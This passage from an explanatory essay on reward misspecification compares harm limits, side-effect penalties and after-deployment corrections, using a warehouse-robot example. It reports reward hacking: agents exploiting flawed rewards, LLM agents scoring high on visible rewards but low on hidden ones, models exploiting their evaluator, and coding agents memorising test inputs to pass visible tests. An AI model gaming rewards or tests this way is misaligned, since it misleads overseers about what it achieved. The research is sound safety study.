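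The abrupt changes are harder to guard against. In one traffic task, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp. Highway traffic no longer had to make room, so average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck there. The jump resembles the one at a critical weight, but here the reward stayed the same and a more capable agent found a policy that weaker ones had missed.

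Testing the reward on ordinary behaviour would have given little warning. In most of the cases, the flawed reward and the true one were positively correlated, even among the policies that exploited the flaw. In the warehouse, recorded harm matches real harm exactly until the robot starts using the back aisles.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector did poorly on at least one task. One detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89 per cent of the time in a traffic task, but only 45 per cent of the time in the epidemic task, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

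### A newer test with language models

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted an older set of small grid worlds so that language models could play them as text. In some of these worlds, the agent receives one reward while a hidden score measures what the researchers actually want. The prompts gave only the grid, the agent's symbol and the available actions.

In an environment where a supervisor is sometimes absent, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. In a tomato-watering task, it averaged 13.3 and 3.4, respectively. A good hidden score could also be accidental. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on a test of whether agents accept interruption, but its reasoning shows that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked straight into it.

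Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward, which widened the gap between the two scores. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which led the models to settle on a rewarding strategy before finding the safe one. Adjusting the entropy bonus didn't help.

Some failures in the study may not be exploits. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one reward tile instead of completing laps. It did badly on both scores, so this looks more like poor play than an exploit. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, so part of its failure came from not knowing the task.

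*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also reports a threshold in one environment, where models exploited their evaluator only above a certain size. Their ability to predict what the evaluator would accept also became measurable at that size.

### Penalties for effects that nobody listed

Side-effect penalties are meant to make up for terms missing from the main objective without requiring the designer to specify them. They penalise change in general, on the assumption that most large, unplanned changes are bad.

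Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many situations the agent can no longer bring about, compared with a baseline such as having done nothing. They chose a penalty over a constraint because some tasks need irreversible actions. A rule against anything irreversible would protect a vase but also stop a robot from breaking eggs for an omelette. With a suitably weighted penalty, the robot would still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty, but it wouldn't walk through the vase to save a few seconds.

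For every penalty in every environment, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences. This would be hard to do in practice, because a designer who could compute that score wouldn't need the penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Their reward for an action is

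R − λ × (penalty / scale).

The penalty adds up how much an action changes the agent's prospects for each of the other goals, compared with doing nothing for one step. The scale is the total of those prospects if the agent does nothing. In the paper's grid worlds, reaching the main goal earns 1 and ends the run, so the agent loses all its other prospects. The penalty then equals the scale, so finishing the task earns 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. If λ is too small, the agent pushes a crate into a corner where nobody can retrieve it.

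Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the written reward might be, and suggest that a designer can start with a cautious agent and lower λ until it does something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range may be very small, so this process can skip it. Suppose careful driving makes nine deliveries, so that weights between 0.5 and 1.25 select it. A designer who starts at 2.4 and lowers λ in steps of 1 gets slow driving at 2.4 and 1.4, then fast driving at 0.4, so the first agent that does more than the minimum also does ten points of harm.

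*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), a follow-up, tested the method on SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which the agent can disturb living patterns that its reward does not account for. On one task, with the default penalty weight of 0.1, the agent earned 98 per cent as much reward as an agent with no penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. At 0.5 it became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on this task and reused them on three others, with mixed results. On the hardest, where new cells appear at random, the agent earned 11 per cent more reward than the agent with no penalty and caused 61 per cent less disturbance. On another, it reduced side effects by only a quarter.

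So a broad penalty can reduce harm that nobody listed, at a weight that carries over to related tasks. But tuning the weight doesn't help if the measure of change is wrong. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With the starting state as the baseline, two of their penalties made the agent take the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would change that state irreversibly. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly either way, so even a small penalty is enough to make it interfere. These penalties got the worst possible score even at the best weight the researchers found.

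Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalised for each unit of waste. Suppose that, at the same rate of production, one reaction releases ten tonnes of oxygen and another releases five tonnes of poison. With any positive weight on the penalty, the controller chooses the poison reaction because it releases less waste, until the weight is so high that the plant shuts down. The designer has to change the measure of waste so that it distinguishes poison from oxygen.

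### Adding the missing objective after deployment

A designer can also wait for people to notice the side effects and then add a term for them. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, proposed doing this with a priority order that puts the task before avoiding side effects. The agent may give up to a set amount of task reward, called the slack, to reduce side effects. They developed the method further in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022).

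Their example is a robot that pushes a box across a room as quickly as possible and dirties a rug that its designers forgot about. The method works as follows:

1. The robot collects information about the side effect. People can answer its questions, approve or correct its actions, or demonstrate the task, or the robot can explore in a simulator.
2. It trains a model that predicts the penalty for each action, including actions it has no feedback on.
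3. It finds the best value it can achieve on the original task.
4. It then minimises the predicted penalty among policies whose task value is within the slack of that best value.

The designer can find the smallest slack that avoids the side effect entirely by solving the task twice, once normally and once without the actions that cause the side effect, and taking the difference. If the direct route over the rug takes 20 seconds and the route around it takes 23, the slack is three seconds. If the rug covers the whole floor, no slack is enough, and the designer has to decide how much delay to accept for a cleaner rug.

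In the original warehouse, this order can select careful driving. The robot can make at most 12 deliveries, so a slack of six allows any policy with at least six, and careful driving does the least harm of those. Avoiding harm entirely requires a slack of eight. The method can also make poor trade-offs, because it uses all the slack it has, even if the last part removes only a little harm.

Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons for keeping the side effect separate from the task. The two may have different units, such as seconds and cleaning costs. Separating them makes the trade-off easier for people to understand and control. It also means that updating the side-effect term can't damage the part of the model that already handles the task.

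They tested the method on box-pushing and on a driving task in which fast cars splash pedestrians. Several kinds of feedback greatly reduced the side effects with little loss in task performance. Corrections needed the fewest samples, but they required a person to watch constantly. A weighted sum did badly with a penalty learned from feedback, but with a perfect model of the penalty it sometimes came close to the best possible result. Much therefore depended on the quality of the learned penalty, and the weighted sum itself was not always the problem.

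The agent must also be able to perceive what the feedback is about. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor surface from the box-pushing robot's inputs, it could no longer distinguish rug from bare floor and became worse at avoiding the side effect. The warehouse robot would have the same difficulty if its map didn't distinguish the back aisles. They restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous. Putting the task first would be a bad choice if the side effect were an injury, and the robot learns about a side effect only after somebody has noticed it.

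### What limits and separate terms still protect

A limit is most useful when the error is in the reward and the measure of harm is sound. Suppose a faulty scanner counts a parcel again each time the robot drops it and picks it up, so the robot can record 1,000 deliveries and 50 points of harm by throwing parcels around. At λ = 2 this policy scores 900, and the robot adopts it. A limit of four points rules it out however many deliveries the scanner counts. The robot may still drop parcels gently all day and deliver nothing, but it can't do more than four points of harm. Similarly, a limit on collisions would have kept the CoastRunners boat from ramming others, though not from circling the lagoon.

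A limit can give some protection even when the measure of harm is flawed. If real harm is never more than k times recorded harm, a limit of d on recorded harm keeps real harm at or below kd. In the warehouse with the back-aisle policy, k is 10, so a limit of 0.4 on recorded harm keeps real harm to at most four points. A weight gives no such guarantee. To rely on the limit this way, the designer has to know k, and no value of k is large enough if some harm leaves no record at all.

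Keeping the terms separate also makes a suspicious result easier to spot. At λ = 2 the back-aisle policy scores 10 and the slow policy scores 4, so the score alone gives a designer no reason for concern. With both terms visible, the designer can see that the robot makes as many deliveries as it does under the fast policy with a tenth of the recorded harm, which is a good reason to inspect the sensors.

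### The risk of false assurance

The same features can make a flawed system look safe. An inspector who checks the warehouse records against a published limit of four points finds an average of one and passes the robot. The owner may then give it more parcels or fewer supervisors, which they wouldn't do with a robot without a safety limit.

Penalising recorded harm can also move harm to places where it isn't recorded. With no penalty, the fast and back-aisle policies tie at 12 deliveries, so the robot has no reason to prefer the back aisles, which have no sensors. Even the smallest penalty on recorded harm makes the back-aisle policy score higher. The real harm is still ten points, but nine of those points are no longer recorded.

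In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues warn that agents trained with safe reinforcement learning can learn arbitrarily undesirable policies if the objective is misspecified. They add that designers can't assume they have listed every relevant constraint.

Software testing shows how far a formal requirement can differ from the goal it represents. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and tests that the agents could run. A second set of tests, hidden from the agents, combined the same features in realistic ways. Nearly all the agents' programs passed nearly all the visible tests. For one agent, Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. When asked to write a compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

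The gap was larger for longer programs, reaching 100 points on some tasks with more than 25,000 lines of code. It was smaller for more capable models, the opposite of the trend that Pan and colleagues found, but it was never zero. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but ordinary bugs may explain much of it for weaker models, since a program with bugs also passes simple tests and fails complicated ones. In both cases, the visible tests make the program look more correct than it is.

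Whether a limit helps or misleads therefore depends largely on where the error is. A limit on damage still restricts the harm caused by a faulty delivery count, but if the sensors are faulty, damage they miss can pass as within the limit. To tell which is wrong, the owner needs a measure of harm not used in training, such as a regular count of broken stock. In the warehouse, that count would come to ten points per shift, while the sensors report one.
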